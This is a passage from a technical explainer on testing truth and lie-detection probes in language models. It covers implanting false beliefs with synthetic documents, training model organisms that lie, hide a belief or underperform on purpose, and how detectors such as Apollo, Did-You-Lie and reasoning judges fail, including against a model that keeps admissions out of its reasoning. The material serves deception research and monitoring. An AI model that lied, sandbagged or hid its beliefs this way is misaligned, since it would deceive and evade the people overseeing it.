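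For comparison, the researchers tried persuasive system prompts and a method that edits individual facts in the weights. The editing method did poorly throughout. Prompted models used the false claims in related tasks but often dropped them when challenged. Models trained on documents usually kept them, even after reasoning longer about possible contradictions.

Each successful implant gives the tester two items on which the truth and the model's belief disagree. The model now believes the false claim and disbelieves the true one it replaced, so the test set has both of the classes needed to compute an AUROC.

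To see which label a standard truth probe follows on such items, the researchers trained one on 200 general-knowledge questions and applied it to both versions of each fact. They counted an implant as successful only if the probe classified the false version as true and the true version as false. For both documents and prompts, this happened on most claims outside the egregious group, so the probe's output on those claims mostly matched the implanted version rather than the truth.

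This is good evidence that such a probe doesn't track truth, but weaker evidence that it tracks default belief. The probe gave similar results on prompted models, which often stopped asserting the claim when challenged. It could be detecting a belief that lasts only as long as the prompt, or detecting which answer fits the conversation.

A stricter test produced a different result. Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in one smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and collected 20 other facts they didn't implant. They trained a probe to separate true from false on 59 of the 60 topics and tested it on the one left out. The probe identified most of the false implants as false, but it missed all those about events after the training data ended and three of the five about conceivable earlier events.

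The stricter probe may have succeeded without detecting disbelief. Words that express surprise were far more common in the documents than in ordinary web text, and part of the probe responded to how normal a statement seemed. The researchers included true implants to keep the probe from simply detecting synthetic training. When they left these out, the probe caught more of the conceivable earlier events. A tester who trains a probe on implanted falsehoods should include implanted truths for the same reason.

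### Which facts resist

The egregious claims were the hardest to implant. A model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems but could identify it as false when asked to criticize a text that stated it. Under a rule that requires consistent answers, such an item gets the label "no stable belief" and stays out of the disagreement set.

A tester can partly predict before training how well a model will accept a false claim. The probability the original model gave to the false option in a multiple-choice question explained roughly 60% of the variation between claims on most measures of success. The model's rating of the claim's plausibility was a weaker predictor. Models typically began to accept a claim after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents, and more documents helped with the egregious claims.

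The most plausible claims can be weak evidence of whether fine-tuning changed a belief, because the original model may already have leaned towards the false version. This was often the case for events after its training data ended. Such a claim can still enter the disagreement set if the fine-tuned model believes it.

Slocum and colleagues found that warnings did little to prevent belief. They put a notice at the top of every document saying that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false, but this weakened belief only in the egregious claims. They did prevent belief by training the model on conversations in which a system prompt called the claim false and told the model to pretend it was true. Once they removed that prompt, the model no longer accepted the claim. The researchers suggest that the model had learned the falsehood as part of a role.

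### The same falsehood with and without belief

Some training produces a model that states a falsehood under ordinary prompts while still representing the truth. *Knowingly Wrong* (Villegas-Suarez, Freire et al., 2026) compares two ways of teaching a model the same false claim, for example that Britain voted to remain in the European Union in 2016. Both use a system prompt to generate answers to everyday questions on the topic.

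In the *instructed-false* version, the prompt tells the model to give incorrect answers based on the claim and never admit that the claim is false. In the *immersive-false* version, the prompt describes a world in which Remain won, including the consequences, and tells the model that it knows this to be true. The researchers then removed the prompts and fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on the questions and answers alone.

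They began with 20 facts and kept the 12 that the original model already believed. This screening is worth copying, because a model that never believed a fact can't be contradicting its own belief when it denies that fact. Those 12 had an AUROC of at least 0.75 on a truth probe. The other eight scored 0.4 or less, and all concerned events after the model's training data ended.

After training, the researchers measured the *surviving belief* in the true fact:

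surviving belief = (mean probe score of true statements − mean probe score of false statements) / standard deviation of scores on unrelated prompts

If true statements average 2.0 and false ones 0.5, with a standard deviation of 1.5, the surviving belief is 1. A negative value means the probe now ranks the false version higher. Most of the immersive-false models had negative values. The instructed-false models made the same false claims but kept more of the original belief.

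The researchers tested whether this conflict affects behavior elsewhere. Earlier cases of emergent misalignment, like the one caused by bad medical advice, had mostly come from openly harmful data. Here the data looked harmless, yet the instructed-false models gave more misaligned answers to unrelated questions for 11 of the 12 facts. Among those models, misalignment rose with surviving belief (correlations of 0.96 and 0.77 on two sets of questions). A fact about Pluto was the one clear exception.

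These results give the probe's readings some independent support, because the answers to unrelated questions don't depend on the probe. But the correlation across facts could have another cause. When a fact is very well established, more of the model's belief in it may survive the fine-tuning, and denying it may also require stranger answers. Comparing two versions of the same fact avoids that problem, although the versions also differ in wording.

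Surviving belief still can't serve as the belief label in a test of a truth probe, because it comes from a truth probe itself. Another experiment in *Knowingly Wrong* shows how much the choice of procedure matters. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues fine-tuned models on increasingly wrong answers about math, trivia, cooking and sports, then measured what they believed in three ways:

| Measure after training | Result |
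|---|---|
| Answers to open questions | As wrong as the training answers |
| Probabilities in multiple-choice questions | Still favored the correct answer |
| Truth probe | Separated right answers from the trained kind of wrong answer less well as wrongness increased |

A tester who relied on open answers would record that the model believes the wrong answer, while one who relied on multiple-choice probabilities would record that the model disbelieves it. Neither label is reliable without further tests, such as checking whether the model uses the wrong answer in a related task.

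The researchers didn't test synthetic documents, so their figures don't show how much belief in the truth remains after training on them. Both papers still suggest that a coherent account of the false world is more likely to produce a sincere false belief, while an instruction to answer falsely is more likely to produce false answers that the model doesn't believe. With either method, the tester has to verify what the model believes.

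### Verifying belief in models trained to lie

A *model organism* is a model that researchers train to show a behavior, such as lying, so they can study it. Many lie-detection tests use organisms that hide a secret or an objective. Their designers often assume that the model knows what it is hiding.

Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of publicly available organisms and found limited evidence for that assumption. For three families, the developers had checked only that the model behaved as intended. Three others offered some evidence of a hidden belief, but the model could have learned a pattern instead. In one of these, Taboo, a model gives hints about a secret word without ever saying it. The word doesn't appear in the training data, but the model may have learned which hints to give without representing the word itself.

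Fine-tuning can lead testers to use the wrong label without noticing. A model trained to give worse answers unless the prompt contains a password may have learned this only as a reflex, and may sincerely say that it always does its best. Testers who label that statement a lie because it contradicts the model's behavior are using a truth label, and a probe that correctly reads the model's belief will then seem to miss a lie.

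Asking the model about itself doesn't settle the matter. Llama 3.3 70B, the basis for many of these model organisms, confessed on 17.5% to 20% of questions about four hidden behaviors that nobody had trained into it. The rate was at most 2.5% for two newer Qwen models.

The strongest evidence of belief in the survey came from Gender Secret, in which a model treats the user as having a particular gender but denies knowing it. Liars' Bench, a 2025 testbed that combines prompted and trained lying, adapted Gender Secret to more models and checked again whether they held the belief. Two kinds of existing detector performed near chance in many of the testbed's settings.

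Some labels in Liars' Bench look doubtful. One part treats a model as lying if it answers a hazardous-science question correctly when the wording is harmless but incorrectly when the framing is harmful. Cooney and colleagues had another model review the Llama examples, and it disagreed with 34% of the answer keys in the "lie" group and 13% in the "honest" group. If the answer key is wrong, an answer labeled a lie may be correct. The reviewing model can also be wrong, so these percentages are a reason to check the answer keys rather than an exact error rate.

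### Thirteen organisms with written evidence of belief

To get better evidence, Cooney and colleagues trained 13 organisms from two Qwen models that write out their reasoning. The organisms covered seven hidden behaviors, including fabricating citations, underperforming on math questions in English, and believing that the user is female. One combination of model and behavior was unusable because the model didn't lie consistently enough.

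The researchers described the behavior in a system prompt and generated about 2,000 questions. The original model answered them with the prompt in place, and a stronger model lightly edited its responses for consistency. The researchers then removed the prompt and fine-tuned the model on the edited reasoning and answers. In a typical example, the model reasons that it knows the user is female and should deny knowing, then replies that it has no information about the user's gender.

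Since the training data included this reasoning, the model might only be repeating it, so the researchers wrote new questions that involve the hidden belief without asking about it. One is a request to translate a first-person sentence about a trip to the bakery into French. A model that takes the user to be female should use feminine endings, as in "allée" and "contente".

| Organism | Share of new questions on which it used the trained belief |
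|---|---|
| Liars' Bench, male user | 49% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B, average of male and female | 60% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B, average of male and female | 78% |

The original female version of Gender Secret answered 23% of the questions as if the user were *male*. Even a model with a firm belief about the user's gender wouldn't reach 100%, because many of the questions have reasonable answers that don't depend on gender.

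On 94% of new problems, including puzzles that disguised the math in a story, the math organisms reasoned about underperforming. These tests make it less likely that the organisms were repeating a memorized script, but they covered only the gender and math organisms. For the four other behaviors, the evidence of belief is mainly the written reasoning.

### How the Did-You-Lie probe works

The Did-You-Lie probe from the persona tests reads the model's reply to a question about whether it has just lied. To train it, Cooney and colleagues asked which country a famous city is in, under three kinds of instruction:

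| Instruction | Answer about the city | Reply to "did you lie?" | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Be honest | true | no | honest |
| Lie, then confess | false | yes | lie |
| Lie, then deny it | false | no | lie |

The third row matters most because without it, the probe could get every label right by detecting whether the model was about to say "yes". The researchers kept only questions that the model answered correctly under a neutral prompt, and removed cases in which an honest model falsely confessed. The probe reads one layer's activations at the "yes" or "no".

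They compared it with two other detectors. The Apollo probe is trained on facts that follow instructions to be honest or deceptive. The Unrelated Questions method uses patterns in the probabilities of the model's replies to 50 yes-no questions unrelated to the suspected lie. The researchers trained all three detectors separately for each model, including each organism.

The main measure was balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, so guessing scores 0.5. These are the medians for prompted lies about trivia and for the trained organisms:

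| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted | Balanced accuracy, trained | AUROC, prompted | AUROC, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated Questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

Did-You-Lie held up best by balanced accuracy but tied with Apollo by AUROC. This suggests that Apollo still ranked many lies above honest answers but had a badly placed cut-off. The researchers had set each cut-off so that the detector flagged 1% of ordinary answers. Someone comparing probes should therefore check both measures before concluding that the signal has disappeared.

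The drop could come from the training or from the kind of lie. To separate the two, Cooney and colleagues prompted the original Qwen 3.5 model with the Gender Secret instructions instead of fine-tuning it. Apollo and Unrelated Questions were still near chance, so they didn't work on this kind of lie even without fine-tuning. Did-You-Lie reached 0.85, which suggests that fine-tuning caused its drop.

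That drop could still mean that fine-tuning changed how the model represents lying, or that the trained model no longer treats its denial as a lie. In the second case, the detector could be right and the label wrong.

### Why the judge of written reasoning had an advantage

A fourth detector did much better on the organisms, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. It uses GPT-5.5 Pro as a judge, which reads the model's written reasoning and answer with the system prompt removed. The test favored this judge because the researchers had trained the organisms to state their hidden belief in their reasoning and kept only responses that clearly showed it.

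The judge depends heavily on this text. On prompted lies, it scored 0.95 and 0.97 for the two Qwen models, but only 0.53 for Llama 3.3 70B and 0.52 for Gemma 2 9B, which don't write out their reasoning before they answer. A model that kept such admissions out of its reasoning would presumably be just as hard to judge, so the 0.82 is a poor guide to how the judge would perform on one.

### Checking whether the belief moved or the probe broke

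A probe's score on an implanted claim can change because the model's belief changed or because fine-tuning disturbed the activations that the probe reads. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, show that synthetic documents can also affect beliefs on unrelated subjects. They used such documents to train four hidden behaviors into Qwen3-14B. Afterwards, the model gave the fictional Tyrell Corporation a 53% chance of being real, up from 3%, and Harry Potter a 55% chance, up from 1%.

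The document training also made probes less effective. Probes fitted to the original Qwen model separated statements about real things from statements about fictional ones with an AUROC of 0.84 before the training and 0.65 after it. On Llama 3.3 70B, the AUROC for the same kind of probe fell only from 0.84 to 0.82. The damage varies between models, so the tester has to measure it each time.

Five steps help to separate the explanations:

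1. Before training, record the model's answers and the probe's scores for the target claim, the truth it displaces and a control set of unrelated true and false statements.
2. After training, ask about the targets and the controls again, using kinds of question that the training data didn't contain. Challenge the model's answers on the targets.
3. Apply the original probe, unchanged, to the controls.
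4. Fit a new probe to the trained model, using other unrelated statements, and apply it to the targets and the controls.
5. Train a second copy of the model on similar material that asserts the truth, and repeat the measurements.

The belief label comes from the answers in step 2, and the probe scores only help to explain the probe's behavior.

| Model's answers on the targets | Model's answers on the controls | Original probe on the controls | Likely explanation |
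|---|---|---|---|
| Changed, and survive a challenge | Unchanged | Still works | The belief moved, and the probe's score on the target is informative |
| Changed, and survive a challenge | Unchanged | Fails | The belief moved, but the probe no longer fits the model |
| Unchanged | Unchanged | Fails | Only the probe broke |
| Changed, but collapse when challenged | Unchanged | Still works | The training mainly changed what the model says |
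| Changed | Changed | Fails | The training damaged other beliefs, so the test needs a new model |

In the second and third rows, the new probe from step 4 can replace the original if it works on the controls. Reporting both scores, as Jayabahu recommends, shows how much of the change came from refitting. If the new probe works on the controls but still classifies a firmly held implant as false, it may be tracking the truth or detecting a trace of the training. Step 5 helps distinguish the two, because a probe that also scores implanted truths too low is probably detecting the trace.

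Nutter and colleagues propose *grafting*, a training method that can prevent some of the damage. They take a version of the model from before it learned to act as an assistant, train it on the documents, and add the resulting change in weights to the finished model. In a test with five false claims on Qwen3-14B, belief in the claims reached 82 on a 100-point scale with grafting and 93 with ordinary document training. The finished model's ability to tell real things from made-up ones fell from 87 points to 81 with grafting and to 67 with ordinary training.

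The grafted model's weaker beliefs don't explain this advantage. The researchers compared it with an earlier stage of the ordinary training, when belief had reached 84, and found that the ability to tell real from made-up was only 60 at that stage. An easier precaution is to start every document with a fixed marker that the model doesn't learn to produce, as Slocum and colleagues did. In tests on the hidden behaviors, Nutter and colleagues found that this removed much of the drift but also weakened the trained behavior.

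## Scoring a probe against both labels and reading the result

Once every item has a truth label and a belief label, the tester can score the probe. The score depends on choices such as the layer and the cut-off, so the tester should make those choices before seeing any results.

### The reporting procedure

1. Freeze the probe. Fix its training data, layer, token position, direction and cut-off.
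2. Score each item once, then calculate accuracy and AUROC against the truth labels and again against the belief labels.
3. Report the disagreement set separately from the *agreement set*, the items on which the two labels match. State how many items each class has and how many the test left out because the model had no stable belief.
4. Score two baselines on the same items, the model's own answer and the likelihood of the text.
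5. Give an interval for every figure. Add results for other layers and for refitted probes as supporting evidence.

Choosing a layer after seeing the results can determine which label the probe appears to follow, as the ally and rival game showed. Lu avoided this by averaging over a band of layers fixed in advance, from 40% to 80% of the way through each model. The token position needs similar care because, as Jayabahu points out, counting back a set number of tokens reaches different kinds of token in models with different chat formats.

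A frozen probe also lets researchers compare different points in a conversation. *Not One Belief* (2026) fitted a probe on the first turn, froze it and applied it again after the user replied. On Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's reading changed with the answer the model kept.

The first baseline, the model's own answer, shows whether the probe adds anything to asking the model. The tester has to get this answer from a question they didn't use for the belief labels, or the answer will match the labels by construction. In tests with personas or misleading reports, the tester should also record the model's answer in that context, since the probe may only be predicting that answer.

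The second baseline is the probability the model assigns to the statement's words, usually averaged per token on a log scale. The model tends to assign a higher probability to a falsehood it believes than to the corresponding true statement, so likelihood alone will often score above 0.5 against belief on the disagreement set. Lu tested for this by removing the part of each probe score that the answer's likelihood and length could explain. Directions fitted to the model's own judgment still transferred between subjects after this correction, while directions fitted to correctness still did not. If the prompts contain instructions or characters, the tests of compliance and of a character's belief from von Klinski and colleagues are worth adding.

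For the earlier example of 1,000 statements, the report might look like this (the baseline figures are invented):

| | Agreement set (960 items) | Disagreement set, against truth (40 items) | Disagreement set, against belief (40 items) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 95% | 25% | 75% |
| Model's own answer | 99% | 5% | 95% |
| Text likelihood | 70% | 35% | 65% |

The probe matches the belief labels more often than the truth labels, but it matches only four more belief labels than likelihood does. Even if the probe and likelihood differed on only those four items, all four differences would go the same way by chance one time in eight. The table therefore doesn't show that the probe detects anything beyond likelihood on these items.

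### How many disagreement items a test needs

If a probe matches the truth label on a share *p* of *n* disagreement items, the 95% interval is roughly

*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

If a probe matches the truth label on 25% of 40 items where the truth and belief labels disagree, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.25 × 0.75/40), or about 13 points, so the interval runs from about 12% to 38%. Because the interval excludes 50%, we can say that the probe follows belief more often than truth on such items. The size of the difference is uncertain, since the share of belief labels matched could be anywhere from 62% to 88%.

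For a margin of ten points around 50%, the tester needs 1.96² × 0.25/0.1², or about 96 disagreement items. If the labels disagree on 4% of ordinary statements, the tester must collect and label 2,400 statements. A five-point margin takes four times as many statements, about 9,600. If the tester instead starts with candidates of which 30% are real disagreements, 320 statements are enough for the ten-point margin.

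A strong tendency takes fewer items to detect than a weak one. If a probe's true rate of matching ground truth is 25%, about 29 items give an 80% chance of ruling out a rate of 50%. If the true rate is 40%, the same chance requires about 194 items.

These figures hold only if the items are independent. "Sydney is the capital of Australia" and "Canberra is the capital of Australia" come from the same misconception, and a probe that gets one wrong will usually get the other wrong too. If 40 items consist of 20 such pairs, and the probe always gets both members of a pair right or both wrong, the interval widens to between 6% and 44%. Lu handled this by resampling whole questions when calculating intervals, so that all the answers to a question stayed together.

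How much AUROC varies by chance also depends on how evenly the items are split. With 20 truths that the model doubts and 20 falsehoods it believes, a probe that ranks at random will score between about 0.32 and 0.68 in 95% of tests. With 4 such truths and 36 such falsehoods, the range is about 0.20 to 0.80. None of these intervals accounts for errors in the belief labels.

### Reading the pattern

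A probe with a low AUROC against truth on the disagreement set has a high AUROC against belief, because the two labels are opposite for every item there. A low AUROC on the agreement set means the probe ranks items backwards by either label.

| Agreement set | Disagreement set, against truth | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| High | Low | Follows belief, or something that accompanies it |
| High | High | Follows truth |
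| High | Near 0.5 | Follows neither consistently when they conflict |
| Near 0.5 | Near 0.5 | Follows neither |
| Low | Low | Follows truth, reversed |
| Low | High | Follows belief, reversed |

The probe in the last row gives low scores to whatever the model believes, including true statements such as "Paris is the capital of France." This row is the easiest to misread, because a tester who looked only at the disagreement set would see a high score against truth and conclude that the probe tracks truth.

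When a probe appears to follow belief, the main alternative explanations are that it follows likelihood or plausibility, so the tester should check its scores on plausible falsehoods that the model rejects. In Yang and Jia's comparison, the probe's scores also predicted which answers the model would take back, which is another kind of evidence that a probe follows belief. When a probe appears to follow truth, the tester should first check the belief labels, because items put in the disagreement set by mistake produce the same pattern.

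A score near 0.5 can be the average of two opposite results. For example, a probe might match the truth on the model's mistakes about obscure buses but match the model's belief on popular myths. Reporting a separate score for each source of disagreement items reveals this, provided that each source has enough items.

Flipping a reversed probe's sign would turn an AUROC of 0.1 into 0.9. But a tester who decides to flip it after seeing the labels has used the test data for training, so the flipped probe needs a new test. The flipped probe may also differ from the one that training on better data would produce. In four of Jayabahu's reward-trained models, the cosine similarity between the final-layer directions of the probe fitted on allies and the probe fitted on both roles was 0.53 to 0.59, where 1 means the same direction and −1 the exact opposite.

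### Beating the model's own answers

Even if a probe matches the truth on the disagreement set, where the model's answers are wrong, the model may not believe the truth. Levinstein and Herrmann give the example of an uncle whose stock tips are wrong 70% of the time. A nephew who bets against every tip is right 70% of the time. His forecasts depend entirely on the uncle's advice, but they aren't the uncle's beliefs, since the uncle buys stocks on his own tips.

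Training a probe on truth labels can teach it to correct the model's errors instead of reporting the model's beliefs. For example, a model that mistakes large cities for capitals may encode both its judgment of whether a city is a capital and the city's size. The probe can learn to lower the scores of large cities and so rank Canberra above Sydney, even though the model never does. The agreement set, where the two labels match, would reveal a correction this crude because the probe would also lower Paris's score, but it would miss a subtler one.

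Levinstein and Herrmann use three conditions from a 2023 paper by Harding to decide when a pattern of activations represents something. The pattern must carry *information* about it, the model must *use* the pattern in its task, and the pattern must be able to *misrepresent* it. A probe's high score against truth labels is evidence only for the first condition. The nephew's forecasts fail the second.

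Jayabahu's steering experiments show that a probe can read information accurately along a direction that has little effect on the model's answers. The probe fitted on both allies and rivals read the secret bit perfectly, but adding its direction to the activations of the reward-trained Gemma model made at most 2 of 1,000 answers to rivals truthful, at strengths up to 1.35 times the typical size of the activations. In a Gemma model instructed to deceive, the same kind of direction moved the rate of truthful answers only between 37% and 52% when the bit was 1. The ally-fitted probe's direction had a larger effect, moving the rate between 16% and 93%, even though that probe was much worse at detecting the truth. Jayabahu pushed every trial the same way, so the larger effect may be a bias towards one answer rather than use of the truth.

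A probe can be useful without meeting the second condition. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, sampled 20 answers per trivia question from Llama-3.1-8B, and 55% of the answers were correct. A probe trained on simple statements accepted 80% of the answers, and 64% of those were correct, which implies that only about 20% of the rejected answers were correct. The probe is therefore a worthwhile filter, but this result doesn't show that the model disbelieved the rejected answers. The 55% baseline also comes from random samples, so taking the model's most frequent answer might achieve some of the same gain.

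### The dispute over negation

Levinstein and Herrmann found that probes fail on sentences containing "not", and this is the best-known case in which researchers disagree about whether a failure comes from the probe or the model. The pair rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's probe for LLaMA 30b, which has 60 layers, trained it on six sets of mostly affirmative statements, and tested it on negated science facts such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". In a second round, they added the affirmative versions of the test facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data.

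| Layer | Affirmative facts | Negated facts | Negated facts, second round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 82.6% | 40.8% | 52.6% |
| 56 | 82.1% | 37.3% | 56.8% |
| 52 | 81.0% | 37.3% | 60.1% |

The results for companies were similar, at 43% to 56% in the first round and 57% to 63% in the second. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had probably learned some other property that coincides with truth in the training data, such as "true and contains no negation" or "true and commonly believed".

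The probes' accuracy on negated sentences slightly narrows down what they could have been detecting. A probe for "true and contains no negation" would call every negated sentence false and get about 50%. A probe that ignored the word "not" would get about 18%, the reverse of its 82% on affirmative facts. The actual accuracy of 37% to 41% lies between the two, so the probes were probably responding partly to whether the underlying affirmative claim was true.

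Bao and colleagues replied that the inconsistency is in the models. For each of eight Llama models, they trained four kinds of probe on affirmative statements about a topic and tested them on negated versions of those statements. They counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success.

| Model | Topics on which the probes succeeded |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, base and chat | 0 of 6 |
| Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, base and chat | 4 of 6 |
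| Llama-3.1-70B, base | 5 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, chat | 6 of 6 |

The choice of probe made little difference in the more capable models. That supports the reply, but the criterion is lenient because an AUROC of 0.51 counts as much as one of 0.99. The two studies also differ in their models, layers and training topics, so the second doesn't directly overturn the first one's results.

*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) offers a third explanation, the layer being probed. On Llama-3.1-8B, probes trained on sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France" were nearly perfect on that kind of sentence from layer 4. On negated sentences, their AUROC was near 0 between layers 4 and 10, then recovered in the middle layers. At layer 7, a direction that reverses under negation explained about 38% of the truth-related variation, compared with about 10%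 for one that doesn't. At layer 12, the two directions explained equal shares.

Bao and colleagues used layers 12 and 13 for the two versions of this model, so their two failed topics may have failed because the model hadn't finished processing the negation by the layer used. That explanation doesn't fit the 2023 result, which came from the last nine layers of an older model.

Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, attribute the original probe's poorer performance on negated statements to the probe itself. They fitted a new probe on negated statements alone, and it separated true from false as well as the original probe did on the original statements. But when every sentence in a set is negated, a probe can succeed by detecting whether the affirmative claim is true and reversing the answer, so the result doesn't show that the model correctly interpreted the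 negated sentences. The model's own true-or-false judgments also got worse on the negated statements, which suggests that at least some of the difficulty is in the model.

All four studies scored their probes against truth labels. Belief labels would help by showing how the model answers each form of a fact:

| Model's answers to the two forms | What a probe's failure on the negated form would mean |
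|---|---|
| Right on both | The probe's training data or layer is at fault |
| Accepts both or rejects both | The model is inconsistent, and the item has no stable belief label |
| Wrong on both | The probe may be reading the model's false belief correctly |

A model in the first row could still encode the truth of affirmative and negated sentences in different directions. This would be a property of the model, but training the probe on both forms could solve the problem. *Social Priors* (2026) describes a single direction on Qwen3-32B, fitted with a method that accounts for negation, that scored 1.0 on affirmative statements and 1.0 on negated ones.

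The researchers then used negation to check the probe on fine-tuned models that each accepted one of four invented worlds. Negating the claims should lower the probe's score for a model's own world and raise it for the other three, and it did for all 12 models they could test. This is close to the test needed to resolve the negation dispute, because the expected result depends on what each model has learned to accept rather than on what is true.

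Switching to belief labels can change a probe's accuracy by at most the share of items on which the two sets of labels differ, which limits how much it could change the 2023 result. It could raise the layer 56 probe's accuracy on negated facts from 37% to the 82% it reached on affirmative ones only if LLaMA was wrong on at least 45% of the negated facts, which is close to guessing. If LLaMA did better than that, the probe is responsible for at least part of the failure. Levinstein and Herrmann didn't report LLaMA's answers to these sentences, so we don't know whether it did. For recent models, the layer and the training data seem to explain most of the failure.

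### Three kinds of label in one comparison

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, argue that models have some truth directions that work across many subjects and others that work for only one. Their main evidence is a grid of AUROCs for Llama-3.3-70B, with probes trained on one dataset and tested on another, but the datasets don't all use the same label.

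| Dataset | What counts as honest |
|---|---|
| Definitions, facts, logic, fiction and ethics | The claim is correct |
| Expectation-inverted | The claim is *false*, because the prompt asks the model to pretend to be dishonest |
| Sycophancy | The answer matches the one the model gave before it heard the user's opinion |

Probes trained on any one of the five kinds of claim in the first row transferred well to the other four. A probe trained on the expectation-inverted data scored only about 0.28 on these claims, which Ying and colleagues report as a failure to generalize.

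The expectation-inverted labels are the truth labels reversed, so training the same probe with truth labels would produce the same direction with the opposite sign. Its score on the ordinary claims would then be 1 − 0.28 = 0.72. Default-belief labels should give nearly the same result, because the statements are simple facts from Azaria and Mitchell's data. The probe therefore transfers moderately well under either label, and the conclusion that it fails to transfer no longer holds. Transfer in the other direction still fails, because probes trained on ordinary claims scored about 0.55 on the expectation-inverted data, and reversing the labels would only change that to 0.45.

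The sycophancy result should be interpreted separately. The researchers asked the model science and math questions, then asked them again with a biography of an expert user who preferred a particular answer. If the model switched to the user's answer, they labeled the new answer a lie. This is a default-belief label based on a single question. Probes trained on other kinds of claim again performed close to chance.

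That finding holds with truth labels, since Ying and colleagues got similar results when they kept only questions that the model had first answered correctly, so that every switch was also an error. It might not hold with in-context belief labels. The model switched on only 8.5% of questions, and more often when it had been unsure or wrong. Some of those switches may be sincere deference to an expert, and a belief probe would be right not to flag them. Asking the model for its own view after the switch, with the user's opinion still in the conversation, would help to distinguish sincere deference from switches that don't reflect the model's belief.

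Ying and colleagues also trained one probe on all the datasets together, and it did well on every one. They conclude that a general truth direction exists. But their labels trained this probe to score true claims higher in most conversations and false claims higher after the request to pretend. A direction that does both matches what the conversation calls for more closely than it matches truth. Testing whether an equally general direction exists for truth or for default belief would require a new probe, trained with that label throughout.

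Changing the training labels can alter a probe considerably even when the activations stay the same. In *Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) retrained a probe after moving statements about invented things, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates", into the "true" class. This flipped up to 40% of the probe's truth judgments, while moving statements from well-known fiction flipped at most 8.2%. These figures don't predict the effect of replacing truth labels with belief labels, which is a less drastic change than labeling meaningless statements true.

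### Typos, translations and lost beliefs

Haller and colleagues asked whether a model's knowledge depends on how a statement is worded. They added typos or stray punctuation, rearranged the word order, or translated the statement into French or Spanish. They used *perplexity*, which is higher when the model assigns the words lower probability, to measure how unfamiliar each version was. For every version, they fitted a new probe and measured how well it separated true statements from false ones.

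On Llama 3.1 8B, the probes started with an AUROC of at least 0.96 on simple statements and got worse as perplexity rose. Probes on most of the ten models also got worse, though the decline ranged from steep in the 70-billion-parameter Llama to almost absent in a small Gemma model. Haller and colleagues conclude that models' representations of truth depend on a statement's superficial resemblance to the training text.

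They refitted the probes because a refitted probe's failure is better evidence than a frozen probe's that the information has become harder to read. Someone who plans to deploy a probe still needs the frozen probe's score, since a deployed probe won't be refitted every time its input contains a typo.

Haller and colleagues say in a footnote that the labels record truth in the world. Their conclusion therefore holds for a probe meant to catch errors, since a misspelled falsehood is still false, but the result is ambiguous for a probe meant to read belief. If typos stop the model from understanding a statement, it may no longer have a belief about that version, and even a probe that reads belief perfectly would score worse against truth. The model's own true-or-false judgments also got worse, and on the simple statements they got worse faster than the probes did. We would expect this if the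 model's beliefs were changing with the wording.

Haller and colleagues repeated the analysis using only exam questions that the model had answered correctly, and the decline was about as steep. But the model had answered the original versions, so this check shows what it believed about the clean statements, not the altered ones. A better test would ask the model about each altered statement and keep those it still judges correctly over several attempts. If the probes still do worse on those, the activations have become harder to read even though the belief is intact. If the decline disappears, the probes were tracking the model's beliefs, and the typos had changed what it believed.
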